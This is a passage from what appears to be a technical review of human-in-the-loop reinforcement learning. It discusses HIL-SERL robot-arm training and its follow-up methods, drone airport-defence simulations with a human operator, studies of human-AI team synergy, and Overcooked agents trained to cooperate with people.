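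The calculation also assumes that conditions stay as they were in the test. The arm's starting position varied by only a few centimetres and degrees on the memory card task, and did not vary on three tasks, including Jenga and the pan. When the researchers moved the motherboard during an insertion or forced the grippers open on other tasks, the arms adjusted or tried again. The researchers showed these recoveries in videos but gave no success rates for them, and they did not test the policies in unstructured environments.

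### The same method in other laboratories

The 100 trials measure how reliable a finished policy is, but not how often a new operator in another laboratory would train an equally good one. Later studies that used HIL-SERL for comparison give some idea of this. They include *UniIntervene* (2026), its successor *UniIntervene++*, *OHP-RL*, and *ReF-HIL*, a 2026 study from Tsinghua University by Luo (a different Luo), Wang and colleagues. The table shows average success rates on real robots without human help.

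| Study | Number of tasks | HIL-SERL | The study's own method |
|---|---|---|---|
| *UniIntervene* | 5 | 81% | 88% |
| *UniIntervene++* | 5 | 84% | 90% |
| *OHP-RL* | 3 | 50% | 79% |
| *ReF-HIL* | 5 | 5% | 96% |

Some of these tasks closely resembled the original ones. HIL-SERL inserted a memory card in 85 per cent of trials in the *UniIntervene* study and a USB plug in 90 per cent in the *UniIntervene++* study, compared with 100 per cent for both in the original study. In the *ReF-HIL* study, it failed every time at inserting a power plug into a socket and at routing a cable with two branches. HG-DAgger, an imitation method that HIL-SERL had outperformed in the original study, did better than HIL-SERL on all five *ReF-HIL* tasks.

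These comparisons probably make HIL-SERL look worse than it is. Each team was promoting its own method and may have tuned it more carefully than HIL-SERL. *ReF-HIL* reached 90 per cent success in 18 to 63 minutes, and HIL-SERL might have caught up later. Even so, HIL-SERL's results of between 5 and 84 per cent show that the perfect scores do not automatically carry over to other robots, tasks and operators. The original study did not measure how much the outcome depends on the operator.

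### Credit for a rescued mistake

A critic may overvalue a mistake that an operator corrects. Suppose the arm tilts a memory card so that it jams. The operator takes over, straightens the card and pushes it in ten steps later, which earns a reward of 1. With a discount factor of 0.95, a critic that learns from recorded outcomes gives the tilt a value of 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. Without the operator, the card would have stayed jammed and the value would have been 0.

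If a careful approach would have taken the arm 15 steps without help, its value is 0.95¹⁵, or about 0.46. The critic therefore assigns the mistake a higher value than the correct action, and a policy that follows the critic will jam the card again. The discount factors in HIL-SERL were between 0.96 and 0.985, which makes the false credit larger. At 0.97, the tilt's value is 0.74.

HIL-SERL has some protection against this. The target for its critic depends on the value of the action the current policy would take next, even if a person took over at that point, and not directly on the recorded outcome. If the critic's estimate correctly reflected that the policy could not free the card, the target would be low. But the only successful actions on record in that situation are the operator's, and a neural network tends to give similar values to similar actions, so the critic can overrate the policy's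 next action before the policy has learned the rescue. Once the arm can free the card by itself, the high value is no longer an overestimate.

Luo and colleagues warn operators against repeatedly giving long interventions that end in success, because these make the critic overestimate values, especially early in training, and can make learning unstable. The researchers found that the policy improved faster when the operator made a specific correction and then let the arm explore. A short correction also leaves the arm to try to finish the task itself, so its failures can lower the critic's overestimates. The researchers did use long interventions at the start, but shortened them as the policy improved.

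The HACO driving agent showed a similar danger when it steered for the edge of the road, where a person had always rescued it. In the original HIL-SERL experiments, however, the final tests had no operator, and the finished policies did not need rescuing, whatever false credit arose during training.

*ReF-HIL* deals with rescued mistakes explicitly. A separate critic learns mainly from successful demonstrations and from the human part of successful takeovers, leaving out the robot's actions that came before. This gives a reference action for each state and an estimate of its value. The program then looks at up to ten of the robot's actions before each intervention and trains the main critic to rank them below the reference. In simplified form, the loss is

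L = max{0, c + Q(s, a_n) − Q(s, a_ref)}

where a_n is the robot's action, a_ref is the reference action and c is a small margin. If the tilt has a value of 0.60, the careful approach 0.46 and c is 0.05, the loss is 0.19. Training lowers the value of the tilt until it is at least 0.05 below that of the careful approach. The operator can also mark a state as beyond recovery, and the critics then learn a value for it that assumes no later success.

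With these changes and a limit that kept the policy close to human actions, the arm succeeded in 91.7 to 100 per cent of 60 trials on each task. Removing the whole system for correcting values cut success on the cable task from 95 to 46.7 per cent. But the researchers did not test removing only the ranking of rescued mistakes, so its share of the improvement is unknown. The ranking reaches back only ten steps, or one second, so if the operator notices a mistake later than that, the action that caused it gets no direct correction. An unnecessary intervention also marks down actions that were fine.

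### When the correction is poor

Assigning credit for an operator's corrections is a problem even when the corrections are good. Operators also make clumsy corrections, or only move the arm out of danger without showing it how to do the task.

Like HACO, *OHP-RL* treats the person's action as preferable to the one it replaced. The policy moves towards the preferred action and away from the rejected one, with a weight that depends on the critic:

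β = σ(Q(s, a_h) − Q(s, a))

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, a_h is the person's action and a is what the current policy would do. If a_h has a value of 0.8 and a has a value of 0.3, the target for the weight is 0.62. If the policy improves and the value of its action rises to 0.9, the target falls to 0.48. The person's influence declines but does not disappear, whereas the weight in Wu's driving method drops to zero once the critic gives the agent's action a higher value than the person's.

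On the easiest task, pressing a bell, *OHP-RL* succeeded in 100 per cent of trials and HIL-SERL in 98 per cent. *OHP-RL* did much better at pushing a ball (70 per cent compared with 36) and moving a sandbag (68 per cent compared with 16). The study does not state how many test trials these percentages come from, so readers cannot calculate confidence limits.

The researchers also tested a different kind of correction. In the sandbag task, operators normally steered the arm back towards a good path. When they steered it only to a safe region, the success rate of *OHP-RL* fell from 68 to 52 per cent, and that of SiLRI, a rival method that partly imitates corrections, fell from 66 to 30 per cent. Operators concerned about safety may well correct the arm this way.

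The bell task shows another limit of rewarding only success. Without the preference signal, policies often moved the arm sideways close to the bell, which can tip it over. This movement still earns the full reward if the bell rings, so a policy can have a high success rate despite the risk.

*BEE* applies corrections to a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. These models learn from many demonstrations and can carry out long tasks, but they often fail at the precise final step. The researchers fine-tuned one such model, π0.5, for each task, then left it unchanged and trained a small policy to adjust the movements it outputs.

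Another network learns how a person would correct each proposal and how consistent people's corrections are for each joint. The adjustment then has to stay close to the predicted correction, measured by

ρ = average of [(a − â) / σ]²

Here a is the policy's action for one joint, â is the predicted human action and σ is the predicted spread of human corrections. Suppose the policy differs from the prediction by 0.1 on two joints, with spreads of 0.05 and 0.15. The two terms are 4 and 0.44, so the difference on the first joint counts nine times as much. The researchers measured the same threefold gap between spreads when people corrected an arm plugging in a phone charger.

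Across three tasks on real robots and one in simulation, *BEE* succeeded in an average of 91.2 per cent of trials, compared with 38.8 per cent for the large model alone and 57.5 per cent for the better of two rival training methods. The largest gain was in hanging up a bag of snacks, where success rose from 0 to 85 per cent. The scores for the phone charger and cloth-alignment tasks cover only the critical final phase, so they overstate how often the robot would complete the whole task. People controlled 65 per cent of the steps during training on the cloth task, but the policy later succeeded in 90 per cent of trials by itself.

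In *ROVE*, a supervisor pauses a humanoid robot when it seems about to fail, and an operator wearing a virtual-reality headset and motion-capture equipment matches the robot's pose to take over. Even skilled operators then tend to hesitate or pull the hand back before they make progress. HG-DAgger, which trains a policy to imitate the operator's corrections, copied this hesitation too and did worse on both test tasks than a policy trained only on demonstrations.

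*ROVE* separates the operator's initial adjustment from the actual recovery. The program subtracts 1 point for each step and another 500 at the end of the adjustment, even if the operator goes on to complete the task. If the recovery takes another 200 steps, its first state has a recorded return of about −200, while states before the penalty have returns of about −700 or lower. The penalty keeps the robot's mistake from getting a high value just because the operator later recovered from it. The program also trains its critic to give more weight to better-than-expected outcomes, so that it learns from the best recorded recoveries rather than the average one.

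Over three rounds of practice and correction, the success rate for erasing a whiteboard rose from 45 to 80 per cent, and for putting bread into a toaster from 56.7 to 86.7 per cent. These gains show that poor corrections can still be useful if the learner does not copy them indiscriminately. But a supervisor who can pause the robot has far more time to respond than a safety driver. The method would be harder to use where stopping is dangerous, such as when a humanoid robot is walking downstairs.

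### Replacing the operator

If people are slow, tired or inconsistent, a program could make the corrections instead. Liu et al. observed when operators stepped in during HIL-SERL training and wrote rules for those situations. Their system, AutoSERL, needs one demonstration and compares the arm's position with the recorded path:

- If the arm strays more than 2 centimetres from the nearest point in a moving section of the path, the program guides it back, unless this would mean going backwards.
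- If the arm makes no progress for 20 steps near the object, the program moves it to a safe point and replays part of the demonstration.
- After a successful attempt with fewer than ten interventions, the program switches off all guidance for the rest of training.

The last rule limits dependence, because the policy has to continue learning without help. In tests, also run without guidance, AutoSERL succeeded in all 50 trials on each of five tasks, including inserting plugs and hanging up a spoon. Each perfect score rules out failure rates above about 6 per cent. Training took 8 minutes each for the two insertion tasks and 25 to 35 minutes each for the three hanging tasks. With the same training time, an earlier system that started with 20 demonstrations but had no interventions succeeded in at most 20 of 50 trials.

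The starting positions did not vary in these tests, which suits a method built around one recorded path. People still had to label each attempt as a success or failure. In the *UniIntervene++* study, AutoSERL averaged 73.7 per cent on five other tasks and needed people to control 14.3 per cent of the steps. In one attempt, the gripper closed without picking up a ring. AutoSERL led the arm back to the recorded path, and the arm carried on as if it were holding the ring.

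*UniIntervene* looks for a lack of progress instead of distance from a path. A network estimates a value V for the current situation, which should rise as the arm gets closer to finishing. The program then calculates a risk score from the latest changes:

R = (1 − V) × Σ γⁱ (ε − ΔVᵢ)

ε is the expected gain per step, ΔVᵢ is the actual gain i steps ago, and γ gives older steps less weight. Suppose ε is 0.02, γ is 0.9 and the last three gains, starting with the latest, were 0, 0.01 and −0.01. The sum is 0.02 + 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.81 × 0.03, or about 0.053. If V is 0.3, the risk is about 0.037, but if the task is nearly done and V is 0.9, the risk is about 0.005. When the risk stays high, the program looks up a similar failure in its memory of past interventions and steers the arm to a better state that followed that failure.

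This reduced the share of steps under human control from 34.3 per cent with HIL-SERL to 14.6 per cent. Success rose from 81 to 88 per cent, but each figure comes from only 100 trials, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The saving in labour is also smaller than it looks, because people provided many of the earlier examples from which the program learned to recover.

In the successor, *UniIntervene++*, people intervened in less than 1 per cent of training steps. Two automatic controllers provided nearly all the help. One returns the arm to a demonstrated path, and the other runs a task-specific program that can, for instance, reopen the gripper and try again. People and software together intervened in 56 per cent of training steps, which gave the policy as much help as before.

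The system regularly switches this help off for a short period to see whether the policy still needs it. The policy passes if it makes enough progress compared with the demonstration and does not stray too far from it. After several passes, the unassisted periods get longer. In a ring-transfer task, the policy's share of control rose from 36 to 91 per cent during training, while its success without help rose from 0 to 88 per cent. Because the researchers tested the policy separately, this is good evidence that it could work alone on that task. They did not test how much the unassisted periods contributed.

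Without the task-specific program, success fell to zero on both tasks where the researchers tried removing it. Somebody has to write such a program for each task, so the method replaces some of the operator's work with an engineer's.

### Safety without the operator

An operator in HIL-SERL teaches the arm and keeps it out of dangerous situations. Automated interveners take over much of the teaching, but success rates and intervention rates do not measure how well they prevent those situations. The original study also gives little evidence about safety. Luo and colleagues did not report how often the arms collided with something or damaged a part. They note that the computer still started after the arm had assembled it, which suggests that training was gentle but does not measure how often something went wrong.

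In AutoSERL, the demonstration keeps clear of obstacles, so guiding the arm back to the recorded path usually moves it away from them. But the rules use only the arm's position relative to that path, so they would not detect a hand reaching into the workspace or a box moved since the recording. Force limits like those in HIL-SERL's controller could make a collision less harmful but would not prevent it.

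A program that watches for progress can miss a different kind of problem, such as somebody's fingers being in the way while the arm moves well towards its goal. *UniIntervene* acknowledges that people remain important for failures that are rare, unsafe or unlike anything in the program's memory. Its tests used a single type of robot at a table, so they cannot show how often such failures would occur in a factory.

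The human supervisor in *UniIntervene++* took over mostly early in training. In the ring task, they controlled the robot for 0.3 per cent of the steps, or about 25 seconds out of 131 minutes. Having so little to do makes automation complacency more likely, but the study did not measure how alert the supervisor was or how quickly they reacted.

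## Drones defending an airport with a human operator

In two studies of a simulated airport, a human operator stays on the team and can take over any of the drones defending it, whereas the people who trained the driving agents and robot arms were supposed to leave once the learner could manage alone. Islam, Das and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Real-World Complex Environment with Reinforcement Learning*, found that drones learned fastest from games in which people had corrected an already trained agent. They also concluded that people and AI together outperform either alone, but published no success rate for the two playing together. Arabneydi, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Design Real-World Human-in-the-Loop Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write that the approach can "create new opportunities for human-AI collaboration", but in their experiments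 computer programs gave the advice during training.

The two teams overlap, and both include researchers from the University of Alberta, the software company AI Redefined and the defence company Thales. Their simulator is a flat map on which defending drones must disable attackers before they reach a restricted zone. A defender flies at up to 10 metres a second and must come within 10 metres of its target. The sensors give noisy positions, and the radar has a 5 per cent chance of missing an attacker within its range.

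In the 2023 study, five defenders face one attacker. Each defender receives the positions of the attacker and the zone relative to itself, for the current and two previous time steps, but not the positions of the other defenders. At each step, it turns one way or the other. The team gets a reward of +1 for stopping the attacker and −1 if the attacker reaches the zone. Each defender also gains a small reward for moving closer to the attacker and loses it if it falls back, so flying in circles brings no net reward.

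### Three layers of control

Arabneydi and colleagues divide the work between three layers:

1. Supervision: a person watches the map and overrides the layers below when necessary.
2. Tactics: a rule assigns each defender an enemy drone.
3. Drone control: a policy flies each defender to its target and disables it.

In the experiments, the researchers trained only the drone-control layer and used a fixed tactical rule that picks the closest enemy. The drone-control policy needs only the position of one target, so the same network can fly five drones or fifty without changing size.

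A simple formula decides who controls a drone:

u = φ u_H + (1 − φ) u_A

Here u is the action the drone carries out, u_H is the operator's action and u_A is the AI's. The switch φ is 1 when the operator is in control and 0 otherwise. If the operator chooses a heading of 90 degrees and the policy outputs 30, the drone flies at 90 when φ is 1 and at 30 when φ is 0, never at an average of 60. Each drone has its own switch, so the operator can direct one and leave the others to the AI.

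In the 2023 study, the operator selects a drone and clicks on the map to set a waypoint. The drone then flies there under human control, and the policy takes over again when no waypoints remain. The operator can also pause the game to think, which would not be possible in a real attack.

### How advice reaches the policy

During training, Arabneydi and colleagues let an expert advise the agent through actions, rewards or demonstrations. The expert's actions replace part of the agent's exploration. If the agent explores half the time and the expert chooses the action in a fifth of those cases, the expert acts 10 per cent of the time, random variation changes the agent's action 40 per cent of the time, and the policy's action is used unchanged the other 50 per cent. The agent explores less as training goes on, so the expert also acts less often.

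Training batches mix the expert's experience with the agent's own, as in PVP and HIL-SERL, and here the designer chooses the proportion. When the program updates the critic, it adds any reward from a person to the environment's reward, as with the button press in the example of the robot pushing a cup.

As in Wu's driving method, the policy's loss combines earning a high value from the critic with copying the recorded action a. Leaving out a term that keeps its commands small, the policy minimises

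L = −β Q(s, π(s)) + (1 − β)(π(s) − a)²

With β = 1 the policy learns only from the critic, and with β = 0 it only imitates the expert. Suppose the expert's action is 0.7, with a Q-value of 0.3, and another action, 0.2, has a Q-value of 0.6. With β = 0.9, the loss is −0.27 for copying the expert and about −0.52 for the other action, so the policy moves away from the expert. With β = 0.2, the losses are −0.06 and 0.08, so the policy copies the expert.

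In the published formula, Q is the value of the recorded action. That value does not depend on the policy, so it could not be used to improve the policy. This looks like a mistake, because actor-critic methods normally use the value of the policy's own action, as above.

The designer sets β, and unlike the weight in Wu's method, it does not depend on how good the advice is. Arabneydi and colleagues list bad advice among the risks of their approach but did not test how it would affect the drones.

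### How much advice is best

Arabneydi and colleagues trained agents for 1,000 games with different amounts of advice and repeated each training run ten times. Agents that received advice 10 per cent of the time learned faster and won more often than those without advice. With advice 20 per cent of the time, they did better still, and the results varied less from run to run. Agents that received advice all the time did poorly in situations that differed from their training. The researchers attribute this to the agents having no chance to explore and learn for themselves.

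They conclude that there can be too much advice as well as too little. But they report no results between 20 and 100 per cent, so the best amount could be 30 or 80 per cent. Full advice also leaves no room for practice, which may explain the poor result. Adding advice while keeping the amount of practice the same would separate the two explanations.

Islam and colleagues also varied how often the agent trained on advice and how much advice it had, using recorded games by a trained agent as the advice. Raising the share of these games in each training batch from 30 to 50 and then 70 per cent made no significant difference to the results. With the share kept at 30 per cent, the agent improved each time the number of recorded games was increased, from 2,500 to 5,000 and then 10,000.

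Such numbers are realistic only if a program plays the games. People took about a minute per game and won 62 per cent of them in this version of the task. Because the researchers used only winning games as examples, collecting 10,000 from people at that rate would take about 270 hours of play.

### A mass attack and a decoy

In one test, 50 defenders trained with 20 per cent advice stopped 100 attackers. Arabneydi and colleagues take this as evidence that human-AI collaboration is important, because no human operator could stop such an attack in real time. But they describe no human action in this test, and the advice in training came from programs. The test shows that the policy works with many drones at once. It is unclear whether the advice made a difference, because they do not say how drones trained without it would have done against the same attack.

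In another test, five defenders faced three attackers, two of which were decoys that flew closest to the zone to draw attention away from the third. The decoys distracted the AI when it flew alone, but with a human operator's help, the defenders stopped the attack. This is the clearest example in either study of a person adding something that the AI lacked.

However, the AI's mistake may have come from the fixed rule that sends defenders to the closest enemy, rather than from the learned policy. A better rule for choosing targets might have dealt with the decoys without human help. The researchers show flight paths for the two outcomes but give no success rate over repeated attacks.

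The researchers call the experiments a proof of concept. A hand-written program and a trained agent stood in for the human adviser during training, and one human expert took part in testing. The results on 10, 20 and 100 per cent advice are therefore weak evidence about human advisers, who get tired, change their minds and disagree with one another. In later work, they plan to replace the programs with a person.

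Their list of benefits also includes "safe & robust", on the grounds that people can step in to prevent harmful behaviour. The experiments measured only success rate, so they did not test this. The researchers could have measured some aspects of safety in the simulator. A defender that fires an electromagnetic pulse has a 25 per cent chance of destroying itself, so they could have counted lost defenders. An attacker's payload can be anything from safe to dangerous, so they could also have counted attacks on harmless drones.

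Islam and colleagues reasonably argue for keeping a person in charge because an AI might mistake a police patrol at night for an intruder, while a human operator would recognise it. The operators in their game never had to make that judgment, because the only aircraft besides the defenders was an attacker.

### What corrections added to training

For their main comparison, Islam and colleagues used a version of the game in which the attacker's route changed every time. People controlling all five drones won 64 per cent of games, and a simple hand-written program won 53 per cent. The researchers then trained agents with 500 recorded games of different kinds. The table shows how often each agent won alone after training, as reported in Islam's (2024) master's thesis on the same experiments, *Human-AI Collaboration in Real-World Complex Environment With Reinforcement Learning*.

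| Recorded games used in training | Games won |
|---|---|
| None | 74% |
| 500 wins by people | 84% |
| 500 wins by a trained agent | 86% |
| 500 wins by a trained agent with human corrections | 95% |

The agent that learned from corrected games passed 80 per cent within 1,000 training games. An agent that learned without recorded games took 5,000 or more, although Islam and colleagues say elsewhere in the article that it took 3,500.

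These numbers exclude the thousands of games it took to train the agent before people began correcting it. If that training took 3,500 games, the whole process needed 4,500 games plus the operators' time, which is more than an agent would have needed to reach 80 per cent alone. Human correction saves games only if a trained agent already exists, for instance from an earlier version of the system.

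The comparison with 500 games played by a trained agent alone is a fairer test of the human contribution, since both kinds of recording need such an agent. Human corrections raised the final success rate from 86 to 95 per cent. Islam and colleagues think the corrected games helped because they were more varied. In those games, the drones visited 2,761 more distinct points on the map than in the games people played themselves, and 4,116 more than in the trained agent's games. This explanation fits the finding that more examples help, but no experiment tested the effect of variety alone.

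The article's statistics overstate how certain some of these differences are. The article uses the Mann-Whitney test, whose statistic U counts the pairs in which a result from one group is higher than a result from the other. Comparing five training runs with five others gives 25 pairs, so U cannot exceed 25, but one comparison has a U of 2,050.5. The researchers must have counted many points along each learning curve as separate results.

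In the thesis, Islam repeated the significance tests with one result per run. The advantage of corrected games remained significant against all three alternatives. Games played by people made learning faster, but the final difference between 84 and 74 per cent was no longer significant (p = 0.67). The 74 per cent baseline is doubtful, because the thesis gives the same figure, 74.18 per cent with the same spread, for an easier version of the game, although its text gives about 90 per cent for that version.

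### Workload

Islam and colleagues measured how demanding the two kinds of teaching were with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a widely used questionnaire. People rate a task on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. In this study, each scale ran from 1 to 21.

Thirty people agreed to take part, and 11 finished. Most were familiar with AI and video games, but about 80 per cent had no experience of drone control or defence. They first played 30 to 40 games in which they controlled all the drones, and filled in the questionnaire. They then played another 30 to 40 games in which they corrected a trained agent, and filled in the questionnaire again.

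The participants reported less mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration when correcting than when in full control, and thought they had performed better. Only physical demand did not differ significantly. The difference was largest for mental demand. If each of the 11 mental demand ratings for full control is compared with each of the 11 for correcting, the rating for full control is higher in about 113 of the 121 pairs.

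But the design does not show that correcting was the cause, because everybody corrected in the second round, after at least 30 games of practice. In an earlier workshop paper, *Human-AI interactions in real-world complex environments using a comprehensive reinforcement learning framework*, Islam, Das and colleagues (2023) noted that people needed time to get used to the interface and game, and planned a warm-up period. Having half the participants correct first would have balanced out the effect of practice.

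The second round also used a trained agent that could win most games by itself, so a participant who did nothing would have had very little work and a good result. The comparison therefore combines the effects of correcting, practice and a more capable partner.

The wording of the questionnaire is another problem. The appendix shows that participants rated how demanding the task was "compared to the previous round", even in the first round, when there was no previous round. Someone who found both rounds equally hard might answer 18 the first time, because the task was hard, and 11 the second time, the middle of the scale, because nothing had changed. Their workload score would then fall sharply even though they felt no change.

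The researchers also used a test meant for two separate groups, although the same 11 people gave both sets of ratings. The other 19 of the 30 volunteers did not finish. If those who found the task most tiring dropped out, the remaining ratings make it look easier than it was.

A lower workload is not always good for safety either. In the thesis, Islam warns of automation complacency, and an operator who reports little effort may have stopped checking. The study did not measure how quickly participants noticed a drone's mistakes or how many they missed.

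### Is the team better than its stronger member?

Synergy can be written as the team's lead over its stronger member:

synergy = T − max(H, A)

T, H and A are the success rates of the team, the human and the AI. Human augmentation, T − H, is a lower standard than synergy because it measures only how much the AI helps the person. People won 64 per cent of drone games and an unaided agent won about 80 per cent, so a team that won 75 per cent would show an augmentation of 11 points but a synergy of about −5. Letting the AI play alone would then give the best performance.

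Islam and colleagues say in their abstract that human-AI collaboration outperforms both people and autonomous agents. However, neither the article with its appendices nor the thesis reports a success rate for games in which a person was correcting the drones. The 95 per cent success rate is for an agent that had learned from corrected games and then played alone. It shows that people can help train an agent, but it doesn't test the abstract's claim about people and agents working together. Participants' higher ratings of their own performance are opinions and can't replace a measured success rate.

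The researchers must have known which corrected games were lost, because they discarded them before training. Eleven people played at least 30 games each, which gives at least 330 games. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the win rate from 80 to 90 per cent, a study needs about 200 games for the team and 200 for the agent alone. It would need somewhat more because games by the same person are not independent, but a useful comparison was feasible. Islam, Das and colleagues (2025) have since published the study in *Neural Computing and Applications*.

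Research on other tasks gives reason for caution. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They included only experiments that measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. The 2023 drone study did not measure all three. They expressed each difference as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of −0.23 means the team scored 2.3 points lower on average.

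| Comparison | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where the person alone beats the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI alone beats the person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

So AI usually helped people, but on average the team did worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone. In one experiment, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the team 69 per cent. But when the task in the same experiment was identifying birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the team 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it.

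The trained drones beat the human players, and in tasks like this human-AI teams usually do worse than the AI alone. But the drone system is only loosely comparable to those in the meta-analysis, where a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output in more than 95 per cent of cases. The drones act by default and the operator steps in only when something looks wrong, so an operator who is unsure can leave a good policy alone. The meta-analysis results also varied greatly between experiments, so their average cannot predict the outcome for any one system.

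Later work has questioned how general the negative result is. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, points out that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect in either direction in the studies from 2022 and 2023. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that most experiments gave people little chance to learn when to rely on the AI. The typical experiment had 30 trials, no practice and no feedback on which answers were right.

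Berger and colleagues re-analysed the same 74 papers and found that only 10 had told participants the correct answers. Average synergy was 0.12 with this feedback and −0.17 without it, but both estimates were uncertain enough that the true values could be zero. The gap was larger when the AI explained its advice (0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without). No experiment had varied only the feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain these results. Drone operators find out who won each game, which should help them learn when to step in.

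*AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated meta-analysis that AI agents keep up to date, covers recent experiments with generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier collection. It again found that AI improved people's performance, but that human-AI teams did worse than the better of the two alone. Results were better when people and AI divided the work. Vaccaro and colleagues had found only three experiments that assigned separate parts of a task to each in advance, and the average effect was positive but statistically uncertain.

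The layers in the drone system allow such a division because an operator can choose which attacker matters most and leave the flying to the policy. Responding to the decoy attack required roughly this. Neither drone study compared this arrangement with letting people steer individual drones.

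## Agents trained to cook with a human partner

Overcooked is a video game in which players cook and serve meals together against the clock. In the version researchers use, a person and an agent share a kitchen and act at the same time, and neither supervises the other. A person who dislikes what the agent is doing can only work around it, whereas the drone operator could overrule a drone.

Agents trained only with copies of themselves work poorly with people. Training with a model of human play helps, as does training with many different partners or in many different kitchens. The newest method, from November 2026, varies both partners and kitchens, and it scored higher with 73 people than five rival methods did. However, people don't always prefer the highest-scoring agent.

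The research version of Overcooked comes from Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, then put the soup in a dish and deliver it for a shared reward of 20. Five kitchen layouts have become standard, including Coordination Ring, where the cooks block each other unless they walk around it in the same direction, and Forced Coordination, where a counter separates them and neither can serve a soup alone.

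### Private conventions

In self-play, an agent learns by playing against or alongside copies of itself. This has produced superhuman players of competitive games such as Go, where an opponent's unexpected mistake only helps the agent. But in a cooperative game, a partner's mistake hurts both players. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, an agent expects 8 points, but its partner makes the wrong move and both get 1.

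Even a partner who makes no mistakes can be a problem. Suppose two players each choose left or right and score only if they choose the same side. Two copies of an agent try both sides until they happen to settle on left, and from then on they succeed every time. Neither copy has any reason to try right again, because it would fail if it switched alone. Now the agent meets a person who goes right 70 per cent of the time. If the agent goes right with probability q, the pair succeeds with probability

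P = 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q)

The agent always goes left, so q is 0 and the pair succeeds 30 per cent of the time. The best response to this person is to always go right, which succeeds 70 per cent of the time. Imitating the person by going right 70 per cent of the time would succeed only 58 per cent of the time.

Carroll and colleagues saw such conventions in their kitchens. In one kitchen with two pots, the self-play agents used only the top pot, and waited beside it while the person filled the other. In Coordination Ring, they moved as if everyone would walk in one direction, and kept bumping into people until the people gave way. These problems did not show up in the agents' excellent scores with copies of themselves.

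### Practising with a model of a person

To prepare an agent for people, Carroll and colleagues took three steps:

1. They recorded 12 to 17 games between pairs of people in each kitchen.
2. They trained a network on half of this data to predict what a person would do next.
3. They used this network as the agent's partner, and trained the agent by reinforcement learning to earn as much reward as possible with it.

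Let S(π, π′) be the average score when policies π and π′ play together. Self-play maximises S(π, π), while this method maximises S(π, π_H), where π_H is the model of human play.

Sixty people then each played in all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than the self-play agents in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the other two. In some cases, it also did better with a person than two people did together. The researchers compared scores but not people's opinions of their partners.

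The advantage was smaller with real people than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people learned to work around the inflexible agents, which the simulated person could not do. The model of human play also imitated people poorly in two kitchens, and it sometimes walked into the other player repeatedly, so the researchers made it move at random whenever it got stuck.

They also tried using the model as the partner. In simulation it generally did better than self-play agents but worse than the agent trained to work with it. When a person is on the way to fetch a plate and needs somebody to fill the pot, an imitator may well go for a plate too. The driving agents and robot arms mostly used human actions as examples of what to do, whereas an agent in Overcooked has to respond to the human's actions as part of its situation.

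### Practising with many partners

Recording people is slow and expensive. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, replaced the human model with a varied group of artificial partners. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), has two stages:

1. Train 32 agents separately in self-play, so that they settle on different conventions. Keep three versions of each, one untrained, one half-trained and one fully trained.
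2. Freeze these 96 partners and train a new agent to maximise its average score with them, that is, the average of S(π, πᵢ) over all partners πᵢ.

In the left-or-right game, suppose half of the partners go left and half go right. An agent that always picks the same side now succeeds only half the time. If the agent can see its partner's first step, it can do better by following. The partners are frozen, so they will never adapt to the agent instead.

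The researchers tested FCP with 114 people, who each played 20 one-minute games with changing partners. After every second game, they said which of the last two partners they preferred. Teams with FCP delivered more soups than teams with self-play agents, agents from a group that had trained together, or agents trained on a human model. People also preferred FCP to each of these, though the preference over the agent trained on a human model was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047). One participant wrote that some partners "seemed to know they needed to move around me" while others got stuck until the participant moved.

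Practising with unskilled partners was essential to FCP's performance. Paired with a simulated human, FCP delivered 10.6 soups per game, compared with 4.7 for a version that had practised only with fully trained partners. With an untrained partner, the figures were 8.6 and 1.0. Real participants stood still much of the time, which an agent trained only with experts would rarely have encountered. Increasing the number of training partners from four to 32 raised deliveries from 8.4 to 10.6, but using 128 raised them only to 10.8.

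The comparison with the human-model method may overstate FCP's advantage, because Strouse and colleagues trained their human model on about a third as much play per kitchen as Carroll and colleagues used. A better model might have narrowed the gap.

FCP's partners differ in skill and habits, but they all learned from the same reward, so none has preferences beyond that reward. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen with onions and tomatoes in which the person wants to make tomato soup. The FCP agent added onions anyway, which made the soup worthless. The paper proposes including training partners with preferences that lower their score.

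Another method, CoMeDi, trains partners to follow different conventions. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), 25 people tried four agents in Coordination Ring. The CoMeDi agent was the only one with which they scored significantly higher than 3.25, the average for people playing with an expert human partner (p = 0.045).

### Unfamiliar kitchens

Each of these agents was trained for one particular kitchen. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) tested FCP and a strong rival, E3T, in 100 new kitchens, and both scored zero in every one. The agents had apparently learned sequences of moves, such as walking to the third square from the left, rather than how to make soup.

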